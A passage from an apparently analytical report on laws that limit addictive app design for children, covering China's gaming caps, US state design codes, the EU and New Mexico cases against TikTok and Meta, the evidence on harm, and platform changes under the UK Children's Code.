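David Zendle and colleagues tested the 2019 rule in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023. They used records from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games. The records covered more than seven billion hours of play from over two billion accounts in China. An account was 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week after the rule took effect as before. The researchers had decided before looking at the data that only a doubling would count as a meaningful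 increase, so they concluded that the rule had made no practical difference.

The data were anonymous, so the researchers could not separate minors from adults, which considerably weakens the result as evidence about children. If minors held 20 percent of the accounts with heavy play, and the rule stopped heavy play on all of them, heavy play overall would have fallen by only 20 percent, a small change by the standard the researchers had set for an increase. But the measured change was a slight rise, and the estimate was precise because there were so many accounts. The rule could have had a large effect on minors only if adults had begun to play much more at the same time, or if children had moved to adults' accounts. If children had moved accounts, the rule would have changed little except who appeared to be playing.

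There is less evidence on the 2021 rule, and it is mixed. Zendle and colleagues ran an additional analysis on data from that period and again found no meaningful fall. But Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for 0.7 percent of the time people in China spent on its games in September 2021, down from 6.4 percent a year earlier. In November 2022 an industry report found that more than three quarters of young players played for less than three hours a week, and it declared gaming addiction among minors basically solved.

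Tencent's figure is stronger evidence that the company enforced the rule on accounts it knew belonged to minors. But a child who logs in with a grandparent's identity counts as an adult in its statistics, so every evasion makes the rule look more effective. Tencent took legal action against some sites that rented out adults' accounts. Both findings can be true if many children stopped playing on their own accounts and an unknown number carried on with somebody else's. To find out how many, researchers would need data on the children themselves, for example from their devices, rather than on accounts. Without such data, China's experience shows that a government can make companies enforce a very strict cap, but not that children play much less as a result.

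### Lists and the one-tap "next" button

Rules on features usually list the features they cover, and a list can include only those that somebody has already noticed. Suppose a legislature bans infinite scroll for minors. The short-video app from the earlier examples replaces it with a large "next" button at the end of each clip. Tapping the button takes a child no more effort than swiping did, and the clips still never run out.

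| Wording | Does the button pass? |
|---|---|
| A ban on "infinite scroll" | Yes, since nothing scrolls |
| UK Code, on data-driven features that automatically extend use | Probably, since the child makes an active choice |
| Vermont's draft rule, on engagement features "without user input" | Probably, since a tap is input |
| Vermont's draft rule, on designs that remove stopping cues | Unclear |
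| EU guidelines, on features aimed predominantly at engagement | Probably not, if the company's aim can be shown |
| Nebraska's law, on features that increase use | The company may keep it but must let the child switch it off |

The Vermont wording comes from rules that the state's Attorney General proposed in August 2026, summarized in Gravel & Shea's *Vermont Attorney General’s Office Seeks Public Comments on Age-Appropriate Design Code Rules* (2026). A stopping cue is anything that gives a user an opportunity to leave, such as the end of a chapter. If a button appears five seconds before a clip ends, with a preview of the next clip behind it, the child never reaches an end, even though the button looks like a stopping cue and the company would certainly call it one.

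The European guidelines come closest to covering a button that loads more content. They list "the possibility to scroll indefinitely" as just one example of a wider category of features to avoid, so a regulator can argue that a button children can tap endlessly belongs there too. They also list needlessly requiring an action to see something new, which fits pulling down a page to refresh it and could cover the button. But the guidelines recommend friction that gives children time to think before they see more, and the company could say that the button provides it. Both arguments are reasonable, and only evidence of how children use the button could decide between them.

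One good argument for listing banned features is that a list is easier to check than a general ban on "features that increase use," which would arguably cover a better search box or a funnier cartoon. In the United States, a general ban might also be too vague to enforce, as California's "materially detrimental" standard probably was.

The other reply is that someone can update the list. Vermont's legislature told the Attorney General to prohibit designs that, in the Attorney General's judgment, lead to compulsive use or impair a user's autonomy, and to review the rules at least once every two years. This arrangement is clever because the vague standard guides the official who writes the rules, while companies should face only the specific rules that result. But the draft rules bring back much of the vagueness. According to Gravel & Shea, they prohibit designs that create a foreseeable "heightened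 risk of harm", defined as a risk of hindering a minor's control over when and how the minor uses the service, and they let the Attorney General consider all relevant circumstances. The Vermont Attorney General's Office's notice of the proposal, *Prohibited Data and Design Practices* (2026), promises companies guidance that is both clear and flexible, but the draft is more flexible than clear for designers making specific choices, such as where to put the "next" button.

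Two years is also a long time in this industry. By the time the official has noticed the new feature, shown that it does harm, and written a rule that survives a lawsuit, the company may have replaced it. Lists of banned features are still useful, because infinite scroll and autoplay spread by working well, and a company that has to give them up may find only weaker substitutes. If the "next" button recovers half of the lost viewing time, the ban still keeps viewing time below its original level.

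A legislature could deal with the button by requiring a stop instead of banning one way of continuing. For example, the app might have to show nothing for thirty seconds after every ten clips. This rule would apply to swipes, taps and voice commands, and an auditor could check it as easily as a ban on scrolling. The company would then experiment with what it shows just before and after the pause, perhaps by always making the tenth clip a cliffhanger.

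It could also require the company to show that children's sessions are substantially shorter with a replacement than with the original feature. Suppose sessions average 40 minutes with infinite scroll, 39 with the button and 30 with the pauses. The company's own A/B test would show this in two weeks, and the button would fail regardless of its name. The law would then limit an outcome, and the legislature would have to decide how many minutes are too many.

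## Limits defined by outcome: compulsive use, risk and negligence

Legislators can prohibit a harmful outcome and leave companies to work out how to prevent it, which avoids rewriting the law for each new version of infinite scroll. Replacing the scroll with a "next" button wouldn't help a company comply if children kept losing sleep. But someone has to measure the outcome and show that the design caused it, and both are difficult.

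### Three definitions of compulsive use

Under the Vermont General Assembly's *Vermont Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* (2025), a company owes minors a duty of care. The company's design and its use of minors' data must not result in compulsive use that it could reasonably have foreseen. The law firm Fox Rothschild tells its clients in *The Vermont Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* (2025) that this duty is "vague (result based)" and hard to meet.

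As introduced in January 2025, the Nebraska Legislature's *Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act* (2025) would have set a similar limit by requiring reasonable care to prevent "compulsive usage". The Legislature dropped that duty and the term's definition from the final text but kept the provisions on listed features. According to LexBlog, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 lengthened the list from five features to eleven, with additions such as autoplay and visible like counts, and extended the law to many companies that the original revenue test had left out.

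A third definition, meant for other states to copy, appears in EPIC's *Model Age-Appropriate Design Code*.

| Text | The use must be | Effect on sleeping, eating, learning and so on | Must the user want to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont's Act | Repetitive | "Materially disrupts" | No |
| Nebraska's bill as introduced | Persistent and repetitive | "Substantially limits" | No |
| EPIC's model code | Repetitive and hard to stop or reduce | "Materially disrupts" | Yes |

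Suppose a fifteen-year-old plays online chess until one in the morning most nights, is tired at school, and doesn't want to play less. His use is compulsive under Vermont's law, because it is repetitive and makes him lose sleep, but not under EPIC's definition, because he has no wish to cut back. EPIC's definition is closer to the ordinary meaning of compulsion, and it doesn't cover a child who is simply passionate about an activity. But it also excludes a child so absorbed in a feed that she has never thought of stopping.

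All three definitions improve on California's "materially detrimental" because they name sleep, which settles one of the questions that troubled the Ninth Circuit, but they don't define how much lost sleep is "material". Vermont also repeats a weakness of the California code. Its definition refers to compulsive use by "a covered minor", in the singular, so one child's lost sleep could be enough.

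### Measuring it

A company's logs provide good evidence of repeated use and fairly good evidence of lost sleep, such as a child opening the app sixty times in a day and still watching at two the next morning. They don't record whether she ate dinner or did her homework, so somebody has to ask her. Psychologists also use questionnaires to measure loss of control. The Social Media Disorder Scale has nine yes-or-no questions, including whether the respondent has tried to spend less time on social media and failed. In a 2022 World Health Organization survey of 44 countries and regions, 11 percent of adolescents showed signs of problematic use.

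Behaviour can also reveal a wish to stop. If a child sets herself a one-hour limit and overrides it every evening, the logs are good evidence of that wish. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. They based the estimate on an experiment with adults, some of whom could set limits on their own phones.

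Meta itself has made measurements of this kind. *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's ruling in the state's case against Meta, cites an internal presentation from August 2022 called "Late Night Use". The presentation reported that 18.3 percent of teenagers using Instagram in a given week behaved in ways associated with problematic use, and that 7.4 percent used it at hours when most people would be losing sleep. A regulator could adopt a measure like the second one now.

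Under Vermont's law, the content a minor viewed can't establish compulsive use, so the state has to base its case on the design. An A/B test suits this requirement because both groups can watch the same videos and only the feature differs.

The duty depends on what a company could foresee, however, which gives companies a reason not to research their products' effects. A company that never studies late-night use has no internal findings that could be used against it in court. The Vermont Attorney General's draft rules partly address this. Gravel & Shea report that the Attorney General could consider industry knowledge as well as a company's own research, so a company could not easily claim not to know what its competitors had found.

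The draft also prohibits companies from using minors' data to infer behavioural traits. Read literally, this could stop a company from identifying children whose use has become compulsive. But the Act lets companies reuse data they already hold when they need it to comply, and the final rules should say that this covers checking for compulsive use. The Vermont Attorney General's Office took comments until 2 October 2026, and the Act requires it to adopt rules by 1 January 2027.

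### Duties to predict the harm

A law can also require companies to predict harm to children and reduce it before it happens. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, services that children are likely to use must assess the risks to children and take proportionate measures to reduce them. They must consider features that affect how much children use the service, and the Act gives autoplay as an example. But the harms in the Act come mainly from content, so autoplay matters because a child who watches for longer is more likely to reach a video about self-harm. A company that kept children up until 3 a.m. with harmless clips would have much less risk to report in its assessment.

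The EU's Digital Services Act addresses overuse more directly. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess "systemic risks" every year, including serious harm to users' physical and mental well-being, and then reduce them. The Act's preamble mentions interfaces that may cause addictive behaviour. These platforms must also assess such risks before introducing a feature likely to have a critical effect on them.

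California's 2022 code required companies to write an assessment before offering children any new service or feature. The assessment had to cover, among other things, whether the product used autoplay, notifications or rewards for time spent to extend use, and whether its design could expose children to harmful content. Companies then had to set a timetable for reducing the identified risks before children got access.

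In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that this duty probably violated the First Amendment. American governments may require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts, such as the calories in a meal. But whether an article about eating disorders might harm a fourteen-year-old is a matter of opinion, and the code forced companies to form an opinion and give it to the state on request. The court thought the duty to reduce the risk made this worse, because a company that had called an article potentially harmful would be under pressure to hide it. California would have used companies to censor material that it could not ban itself. The court applied strict scrutiny and found less restrictive options, including voluntary filters and education.

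California had argued that the assessments dealt with products and data, much as companies report other business risks. The judges accepted that a duty to measure some kinds of risk might be lawful, but they objected to making companies measure the risk that children would encounter disfavoured speech. They blocked the entire assessment duty, including the questions on autoplay and notifications, which had little to do with content. If the legislature had left out the content questions, the engagement questions might well be in force today.

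EPIC wrote its model code with this in mind. A company would assess only the risk that a design feature causes compulsive use, and nothing in the duty would require it to assess any media. If the risk is reasonably foreseeable, the company must look for a "reasonable alternative design", an idea from product liability law, and make the least risky one the default. Write R for the risk of compulsive use among minors and B for the benefit to them. The company must switch from its current design to a less risky alternative unless:

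B(current) − B(alternative) substantially exceeds R(current) − R(alternative)

Suppose infinite scroll leads to compulsive use in 6 of every 100 minors, and a pause after every ten clips lowers this to 4. The company would have to adopt the pauses unless they made the app worse for children by enough to outweigh preventing those two cases. Its lost advertising revenue wouldn't count, which improves on companies' current guardrail metrics. But the rule is a penalty rather than a side constraint, because benefits to some minors can outweigh harm to others. It also requires comparing an evening's fun with a lost night's sleep on a common scale. The company would make the initial comparison, and would have to keep the supporting experiments for ten years and give its records to an independent auditor every year.

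### The European cases against TikTok and Meta

The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and against Meta in May 2024, both partly over addictive design. The Meta case covers Facebook and Instagram and also concerns "rabbit holes", in which a recommender shows a user more and more of the same kind of material.

The Commission had an early success in enforcing the duty to assess risks before launch. In April 2024 TikTok released an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain that gave users points for watching and liking videos, which they could exchange for rewards such as shopping vouchers. The Commission objected that TikTok hadn't first assessed whether this would be addictive. TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. The Commission only had to prove that TikTok had launched the app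 without the required assessment, not that anyone had become addicted.

The main TikTok case is harder because it concerns the product itself. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalized recommender broke the Digital Services Act. It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often users opened it. It also said users could dismiss the app's screen-time tools too easily. It suggested phasing out infinite scroll, adding effective breaks and changing the recommender. TikTok rejected the findings. A company can reply to preliminary findings and offer commitments before the Commission makes a final decision.

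The Commission started from a general duty to reduce risk and ended with a list of features. Regulators probably can't avoid naming features, since a company told only that its product is too addictive will ask what to change. A list that follows an investigation of one company's data is likely to fit that company better than one a legislature draws up in advance, but the Commission's list took two years to reach even a preliminary stage.

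### Two verdicts against Meta

American courts have meanwhile applied much older law to the same designs. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman sued, saying that apps designed to hook her had harmed her as a child. Meta's lawyers blamed her difficulties on her family life. In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million in total. TikTok and Snap had settled just before the trial, according to Claims Journal (2026). Negligence law required the apps to be a substantial factor in her difficulties, but they didn't have to be the only cause.

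New Mexico's case began with deception claims. The jury decided, also in March, that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times, and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, a total of $375 million. It counted young people who wouldn't have used the platforms if they had been properly informed of the risks. The jury therefore penalized Meta for what it told people, and a company could in principle avoid such a penalty by describing an addictive product honestly.

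The design came up in a second phase, which Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard without a jury in May. The state argued that Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares. Meta compared itself to a polluting factory, which a court may order to stop its emissions but not to shut down. Biedscheid used the comparison against the company, treating the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its product, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as the pollution, which reached schools, hospitals and the police.

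### What the New Mexico judge ordered and refused

On 6 August 2026, Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million and to change Facebook and Instagram for users in New Mexico. The money goes into a fund to repair the harm, including $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening, though some reports wrongly called it a fine. The state had asked for $3.7 billion (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*). The judge cut a proposed fifteen-year plan to five years, declined to make Meta pay for new clinics, and reduced the sum because other companies share the blame.

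| Subject | Ordered for New Mexico | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Time | No more than 90 hours a month for under-18s, across both apps | |
| Notifications | None to minors from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours, except urgent alerts and messages from connections | |
| Like counts | Hidden from minors unless a parent agrees | |
| Autoplay and infinite scroll | Information for families about the risks | Any change to the features |
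| Recommendations | Never recommend a minor's account to an unconnected adult | Any change to how the algorithm ranks content |
| Contact | Minors' accounts private by default; no messages from unconnected adults | An end to encrypted messages on Facebook |
| Age | Treat a user who seems to be under 18 as a minor until the user proves otherwise | The state's stricter checks |
| Oversight | Written reports to the court twice a year | An independent child safety monitor |

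The order also restricts Meta's chatbots, requires a person to review reports of child sexual exploitation within 48 hours, and leaves WhatsApp alone.

Fortune (2026) reported before the second phase that New Mexico wanted both the 90-hour cap and a ban on infinite scroll and autoplay. It got the cap. Ninety hours a month is three hours a day, so most teenagers will never reach the cap. According to trial evidence, the top 1 percent of New Mexico's teenagers by time on Facebook spent at least 290 minutes a day there, or about 145 hours a month, so the cap would greatly reduce their use. But the cap is monthly, so a child could spend nine hours a day on Instagram for ten days before it took effect.

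The New Mexico First Judicial District Court found that autoplay, infinite scroll, like counts and notifications together make Meta's product "irresistibly compelling" for many young users. But Judge Biedscheid did not restrict autoplay or infinite scroll, for two reasons. Meta was the only company before him, and teenagers might leave for its competitors if it alone lost features that the whole industry uses. These features also determine how users see other people's posts, so restricting them might violate the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. He thought like counts and notifications were further removed from content. The Ninth Circuit had taken the opposite view of like counts a year earlier. Its rulings don't bind a New Mexico court, but Meta is likely to cite that one on appeal.

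He added that the state's requests about the algorithm were "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". This criticism is fair, and the state could have addressed it. One of its own experts had testified that Meta could optimize for well-being or for what users say they value, but a judge can't easily tell whether a company has done so. The state could instead have asked Meta to reduce the share of teenagers who use Instagram at hours that cut into their sleep from 7.4 percent to 4 percent within two years, by any means it chose. The order contains one target of this sort, which requires Meta to improve its rate of detecting new child abuse images by at least 5 percent over the five years, measured against a baseline that Meta itself reports.

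Meta has said it will appeal and has no deadline for introducing the features, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. If Meta posts a bond, the five-year period pauses during the appeals.

Three weeks after the order, Meta reached its settlement with most of the other states. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) puts the main agreement at up to $17.1 billion and a separate one with Texas at more than $1 billion. New Mexico and Florida did not join, as Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states* reports. The settlement ended a trial brought by four states before the jury could decide whether Meta's designs had harmed children. Other juries may still decide that question, because thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue, according to EPIC's *Meta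 Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

### The evidence on harm

Both sides in New Mexico called scientists. For the state, Zachary Ward estimated from a 2023 survey of pupils and from published research that 26 percent of young people in New Mexico with symptoms of depression would not have had them without social media. A figure like this usually comes from a formula for the "attributable fraction". If p is the share of people exposed to something and RR is how many times likelier they are to have the condition, then:

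attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) ÷ [1 + p(RR − 1)]

If 70 percent of teenagers are heavy users, for example, and heavy users are 1.5 times as likely to be depressed, the formula gives 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or 26 percent. That is right only if heavy use causes all of the extra depression. If half of the extra risk arises because depressed teenagers turn to their phones, the relative risk falls to 1.25 and the result to 15 percent. Ward adjusted for the other factors the survey recorded, but a survey taken at one time can't show whether the heavy use or the depression came first.

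Studies that follow children over time have produced conflicting results on whether social media use leads to poorer mental health. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) tracked nearly 12,000 American children and found that when a child's social media use rose, depressive symptoms tended to rise the following year, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. Qiqi Cheng and colleagues (2025) followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 in Greater Manchester over three school years and found no evidence that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression later.

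Experiments give better evidence of cause, but they mostly study adults. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid more than 35,000 Americans to leave Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election, most for one week and the rest for six. The longer break improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. The Facebook effect would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Christopher Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect that he couldn't distinguish from zero. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch replied that he had mixed very short breaks, which may cause something like withdrawal, with longer ones that help.

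*Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), a widely cited study by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, found that students' mental health got worse after Facebook arrived at their colleges. Because Facebook reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, the study is strong evidence that Facebook caused the decline. But it gives little support to laws against engagement features. Facebook had no ranked feed, autoplay or infinite scroll in those years, and the researchers thought students were suffering from comparing themselves with others.

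A study by Yunyu Xiao and colleagues (2025) best supports a limit on compulsive use in particular. It followed 4,285 American children for four years from about the age of ten. Children whose use became increasingly addictive, for example because they felt unable to stop, were two to three times as likely to report suicidal behaviour or thoughts. Total screen time at the start made no difference. If these findings hold up, legislators should worry less about how long children use screens than about whether they can stop, although distress could also cause children to lose control.

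Biedscheid preferred the state's experts. Three of Meta's witnesses had said that the research doesn't definitively establish cause, and he thought they had considered too little of the evidence. A civil case requires proof only that a claim is more likely than not, so his finding is compatible with scientists' doubts. He also wrote that, even without the percentages, features which encourage use at all hours would very probably increase anxiety, depression and sleep loss. This is convincing for sleep, because watching clips at two in the morning directly takes time from it. It is much less convincing for depression, where the average effects look small and the direction of cause is in dispute. A limit defined by lost sleep would therefore be easier to defend than one defined by mental health generally.

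### A lonely fourteen-year-old

Suppose a fourteen-year-old boy moves to a new town over the summer and knows nobody. He used to spend an hour a day on a short-video app. Now he spends five, goes to bed at 1 a.m., and is falling behind at school. The app hasn't changed. The company says loneliness is the cause, and his parents blame autoplay and the endless feed. An all-knowing observer might fill in the following table, in minutes a day.

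| | App without these features | App with them |
|---|---|---|
| With friends | 45 | 60 |
| Lonely | 120 | 300 |

Both are right. He would watch 180 fewer minutes without the features and 240 fewer without the loneliness. Those are 60 and 80 percent of his 300 minutes, which add up to 140 percent, so it makes no sense to ask a court to divide the blame into shares that add up to 100 percent.

New Mexico law sensibly doesn't require a cause to be the only one, as long as it is a significant link to the harm. Biedscheid also drew on the "eggshell plaintiff" rule, under which a defendant is responsible even if the injured person was unusually vulnerable, so Meta couldn't excuse itself by saying that the state's teenagers already were. By the same reasoning, the boy's loneliness wouldn't excuse the app's maker. In Vermont his use would count as compulsive because it is repetitive, it makes him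 lose sleep, and the app's design helped to cause it. Under EPIC's definition, whether it is compulsive depends on whether he wants to stop, and he may not want to, since he has nothing else to do.

But a court doesn't have the table. It knows that a boy watches for five hours, and has to guess how long he would have watched with a different app. If he would have watched for 280 minutes rather than 120, the features added only 20 minutes and the company should win. The best evidence would be an experiment on teenagers like him, which only the company can easily run.

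An ordinary A/B test could miss this boy. If 5 percent of young users are lonely in this way and the features add 180 minutes for them but 15 for users with friends, the average increase is about 23 minutes. A manager could see this as a modest success. A legislature that wants to protect him should limit the share of children with very heavy or very late use rather than average use.

New Mexico's cap would cut his use from five hours a day to three, including any time he spends writing to his old friends. Removing the features would cut it to two hours without limiting his messages.

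## What companies changed

The large platforms began announcing protections for children long before a court ordered Meta to redesign its apps. Many of the announcements came in the months before September 2021, when companies had to conform to the UK Code. Two research projects have counted these announcements.

*UK Age-Appropriate Design Code Impact Assessment* (Mootz and Blocker, 2024), written for the American research institute Children and Screens, found 91 changes that affected minors in Britain and brought services closer to the Code. It covered six services that many children use: YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat, Instagram, Amazon's marketplace and Google Search. Five researchers identified the changes by reading the companies' press releases from May 2018 to September 2023.

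*Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (Wood, 2024), a report for the London School of Economics and the 5Rights Foundation, counted 128 changes at Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap between 2017 and early 2024, again from the companies' announcements. Wood sorted them into 63 defaults, 37 tools, 21 pieces of information such as screen-time reminders, and 7 kinds of support such as ways to report abuse. The year with the most changes was 2021, with 42, of which 25 were defaults. Wood also asked 50 companies for details, and eight replied.

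A second report by Wood, covering 2024 to 2026, records 108 changes found in a search of 70 platforms, including games and AI chatbots (5Rights Foundation, *Impact of regulation of children’s digital lives*, 2026). Only five platforms replied this time, and several large ones said they lacked the resources.

These are among the most consequential changes:

| Date | Company | Change | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
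| January 2021 | TikTok | Accounts of under-16s private | Default |
| July 2021 | Instagram | New accounts of under-16s private (under-18s in some countries) | Default |
| 2021 | Meta | Advertisers can target under-18s only by age, gender and location | Default |
| August 2021 | TikTok | No push notifications after 9 p.m. for ages 13 to 15, or after 10 p.m. for ages 16 and 17 | Default |
| August 2021 | YouTube | Autoplay off and break reminders on for under-18s | Default |
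| 2023 | TikTok and Snap | Users can switch off personalized recommendations | Tool |
| 2023 | All four companies | No advertising to children based on profiling, in response to EU law | Default |
| January 2024 | Instagram | A nudge after ten minutes of late-night use | Information |

TikTok's notification curfew and YouTube's autoplay default limit engagement most directly, but they aren't typical of the changes companies made. Mootz and Blocker put only 11 of the 91 changes they classified under time management. They put 44 under safety and well-being, a category that includes filters for bullying comments.

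### What a count of announcements can show

Wood's count gives every change the same weight. Parental controls for the web browser in Meta's virtual-reality headset count as much as private accounts for every new Instagram user under 16. Four of the changes for 2024 come from a single Meta announcement. Wood warns that the totals depend on how finely one divides such announcements, and that a company with more changes isn't necessarily safer.

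The researchers also counted only changes that protect children. Instagram launched Reels, an endless feed of short videos, in August 2020, during both study periods, but neither total includes it. If a company announced ten protections and one new feature that outweighed them all, its count would still rise by ten.

Companies' reasons for the changes are harder still to establish. Only five of the announcements Wood read mentioned a law. Four named the EU's Digital Services Act, one named an EU directive on audiovisual media, and none named the UK Code. But Wood found that 21 of the default changes came in the summer and early autumn of 2021, around the Code's deadline. Companies were also franker with legislators than with the public. Google told the UK Parliament that it had added protections to comply with the Code, and a TikTok executive told a committee in September 2020 that it was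 "already changing our business operations". The timing and these statements are good evidence that the Code caused many of the changes in 2021.

The UK's Children's Code didn't cause all of the changes. The 42 counted for 2021 include four that Instagram announced on 7 December, three months after the code's deadline and the day before Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified to the US Senate about teenagers' safety. Later changes are harder to trace to one law, because the Digital Services Act, California's code and the UK's Online Safety Act all passed within about a year. Some changes followed bad publicity. In April 2024, Snap turned off by default a feature that showed paying users how they ranked among a friend's friends, after concern that it made children anxious.

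Wood is a former deputy commissioner of the ICO, and Baroness Kidron, who secured the Code in Parliament, co-wrote the foreword to the first report. These ties are a reason for some caution about the first report's favourable conclusions. They also make the second report more credible, because it is much less flattering to the regulators.

### From defaults to tools

Defaults were the largest group of changes at Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap up to 2024. Over the next two years, tools became the largest group, and parental controls were the most common tool, according to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026). 5Rights Foundation's *Regulation is making digital spaces safer for children* notes that defaults remained the main type of change at smaller social networks, games and AI services, largely because so many of them introduced age checks.

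The shift matters because few families use the tools. Wood's first report cites a *Washington Post* story in which unnamed sources at Meta said that fewer than 10 percent of teenagers on Instagram had turned on parental supervision, and that fewer than 10 percent of those teenagers' parents had adjusted a setting. If both figures are right, parents had used supervision to adjust settings for fewer than 1 percent of teenagers on Instagram.

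Posos Devrani (2026) argues in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem* that large companies now put their effort into changes that are easy to announce and hard to verify. She also mentions the more innocent explanation that these companies had already built their defaults. If a company made children's accounts private in 2021, a count of changes made in 2025 would not include that change, even though the accounts are still private.

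The innocent explanation is less convincing because the large companies still have defaults they could adopt. In 2026 the European Commission was still objecting to TikTok's autoplay, and Meta's settlement left Meta's autoplay on by default. Adopting the remaining defaults would reduce viewing time, which is probably why the companies are offering tools instead.

The British government has decided to go further than the Code. In June 2026 it announced a plan, described in its *Fact sheet*, to ban under-16s from social media on the Australian model. In July it added default protections for 16- and 17-year-olds against infinite scroll and overnight use.

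### How many children the ICO reached

In April 2024 the ICO began a two-year campaign to get social media and video platforms to follow the Code, with the equivalent of about 22 full-time staff. The ICO's *Children's code strategy* (November 2025), an interim review by its own economists, reports that eight platforms improved their practices as a result. The changes affected at least 747,000 British children aged 3 to 17, or 6 percent of that age group.

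The economists combined survey data on which apps children use with official population figures. Many children use several apps, so if 500,000 use one improved platform and 400,000 use another, the number of different children could be anywhere from 500,000 to 900,000. The ICO therefore published a minimum. Adding up each platform's users gives 2 million, or 3 million with the platforms that were still planning changes. The ICO's *Children's Code Strategy progress update* (December 2025), which covers changes up to October, raised the minimum to one million children and the number of improved platforms to 11.

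"Affected" here means only that a child used a platform that had changed something. The video site Dailymotion added a plain-language summary of its terms and a reminder, shown before a child uploads a video, not to disclose personal information. The work took its staff a few hours. A child who only watches videos there would apparently count as affected. The ICO acknowledges that it has no evidence yet of how children experience the changes.

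The results by subject, as of May 2025, are more informative than the total:

| Subject | Platforms the ICO engaged | Made changes | Planned changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender systems | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Targeted advertising | 21 | 4 | 1 |
| Private profiles | 21 | 4 | 7 |
| Location sharing | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| Data of under-13s | 12 | 2 | 2 |

The first row concerns engagement optimization, and no platform had changed anything. The ICO offered two companies a voluntary audit of their recommenders, and both declined. It then opened an investigation into TikTok's recommender, but TikTok appealed against the demand for documents and doesn't have to hand any over while the appeal is pending. Letters from the regulator got companies to change privacy settings, which an outsider can check by opening an account, but not recommenders, which an outsider can't inspect and which generate most of the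 companies' viewing time.

The ICO's staff were fairly confident that their campaign had at least partly caused most of the changes. There is less evidence from companies, since the economists interviewed only three. Dailymotion said it would have acted later and differently without the ICO. X said it would have stopped showing advertisements to minors anyway, but couldn't say whether it would have removed their option to share a precise location.

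Some platforms complied by excluding children. The ICO had questions about privacy defaults at 12 platforms, and two, the photo site Flickr and the social app Befriend, responded by barring under-18s. This removes the risk to children's data, but it also prevents teenage photographers from using Flickr.

### Comparisons that would reveal more

TikTok's curfew is a good way to test whether a change helped. Between 9 and 10 p.m., the app sends notifications to 16-year-olds but not to 15-year-olds, and users just before and just after their sixteenth birthday should be alike in most other ways. Other settings also change at 16, but comparing the results with the hour before the curfew would account for that.

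| Average minutes on the app (invented figures) | Just under 16 | Just over 16 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 9 p.m. | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| 9 to 10 p.m. | 12 | 15 | 3 |

With these figures, the curfew would save about two minutes an evening. False birth dates would make the result less accurate, but TikTok already has the data and could do the calculation in a day.

Researchers can also compare countries. Instagram made new accounts private for 16- and 17-year-olds in some countries but not in others, so a researcher could compare how often strangers contacted teenagers in each group. But companies often prevent such comparisons by introducing a change everywhere. Dailymotion launched its upload reminder in Britain and then extended it worldwide, which was good for children elsewhere but left researchers without a comparison group for British children.

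Surveys of children are better evidence than a list of announcements because they measure what reaches children. Ofcom found that among children whom a service asked to verify their age, the share who encountered a highly effective check rose from 25 percent in July 2025 to 43 percent in January 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance* (2026). The Online Safety Act's child safety duties took effect in July 2025, but the survey evidence lacks a comparison group.

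### Fewer videos and games for children

Economists have made proper comparisons for two earlier American changes, though they studied the supply of children's content rather than children's welfare. In 2019 YouTube settled a case with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, over its use of children's data. From January 2020 it limited personalization on videos "made for kids", including personalized advertisements, subscriber notifications and playlists. The limits applied to these videos regardless of who was watching. Collins explains in *FTC Reaches Landmark Settlement Regarding Kids’ Privacy* that channel owners had to identify their own child-directed content.

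Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *COPPAcalypse?*, followed 5,066 top American channels and compared those that made videos for children with the rest. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other:

effect = (children's channels after − before) − (other channels after − before)

If children's channels went from 100 videos to 90 while other channels went from 100 to 103, the estimated effect would be −10 − 3 = −13 videos.

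They found that the children's channels produced 13 percent less content and moved towards videos for other audiences, so the supply of children's videos presumably fell by more than that. Quality also fell. The share of original content dropped by 11 percent, manual captioning by 27 percent and viewers' ratings by 10 percent. Views fell by 20 percent, and the largest children's channels took a greater share of the remaining views.

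The fall in views may overstate how much less children watched. If a child watches ten videos on a gaming channel instead of ten on a children's channel, the gap in views between the two groups of channels grows by twenty, though she watches as much as before. This could have happened often, since *YouTubers Not madeForKids* (2022) found that only about a quarter of the channels it examined with videos suitable for children carried the "made for kids" label exclusively. The pandemic may have made the fall look smaller, since school closures probably raised demand for children's videos in particular.

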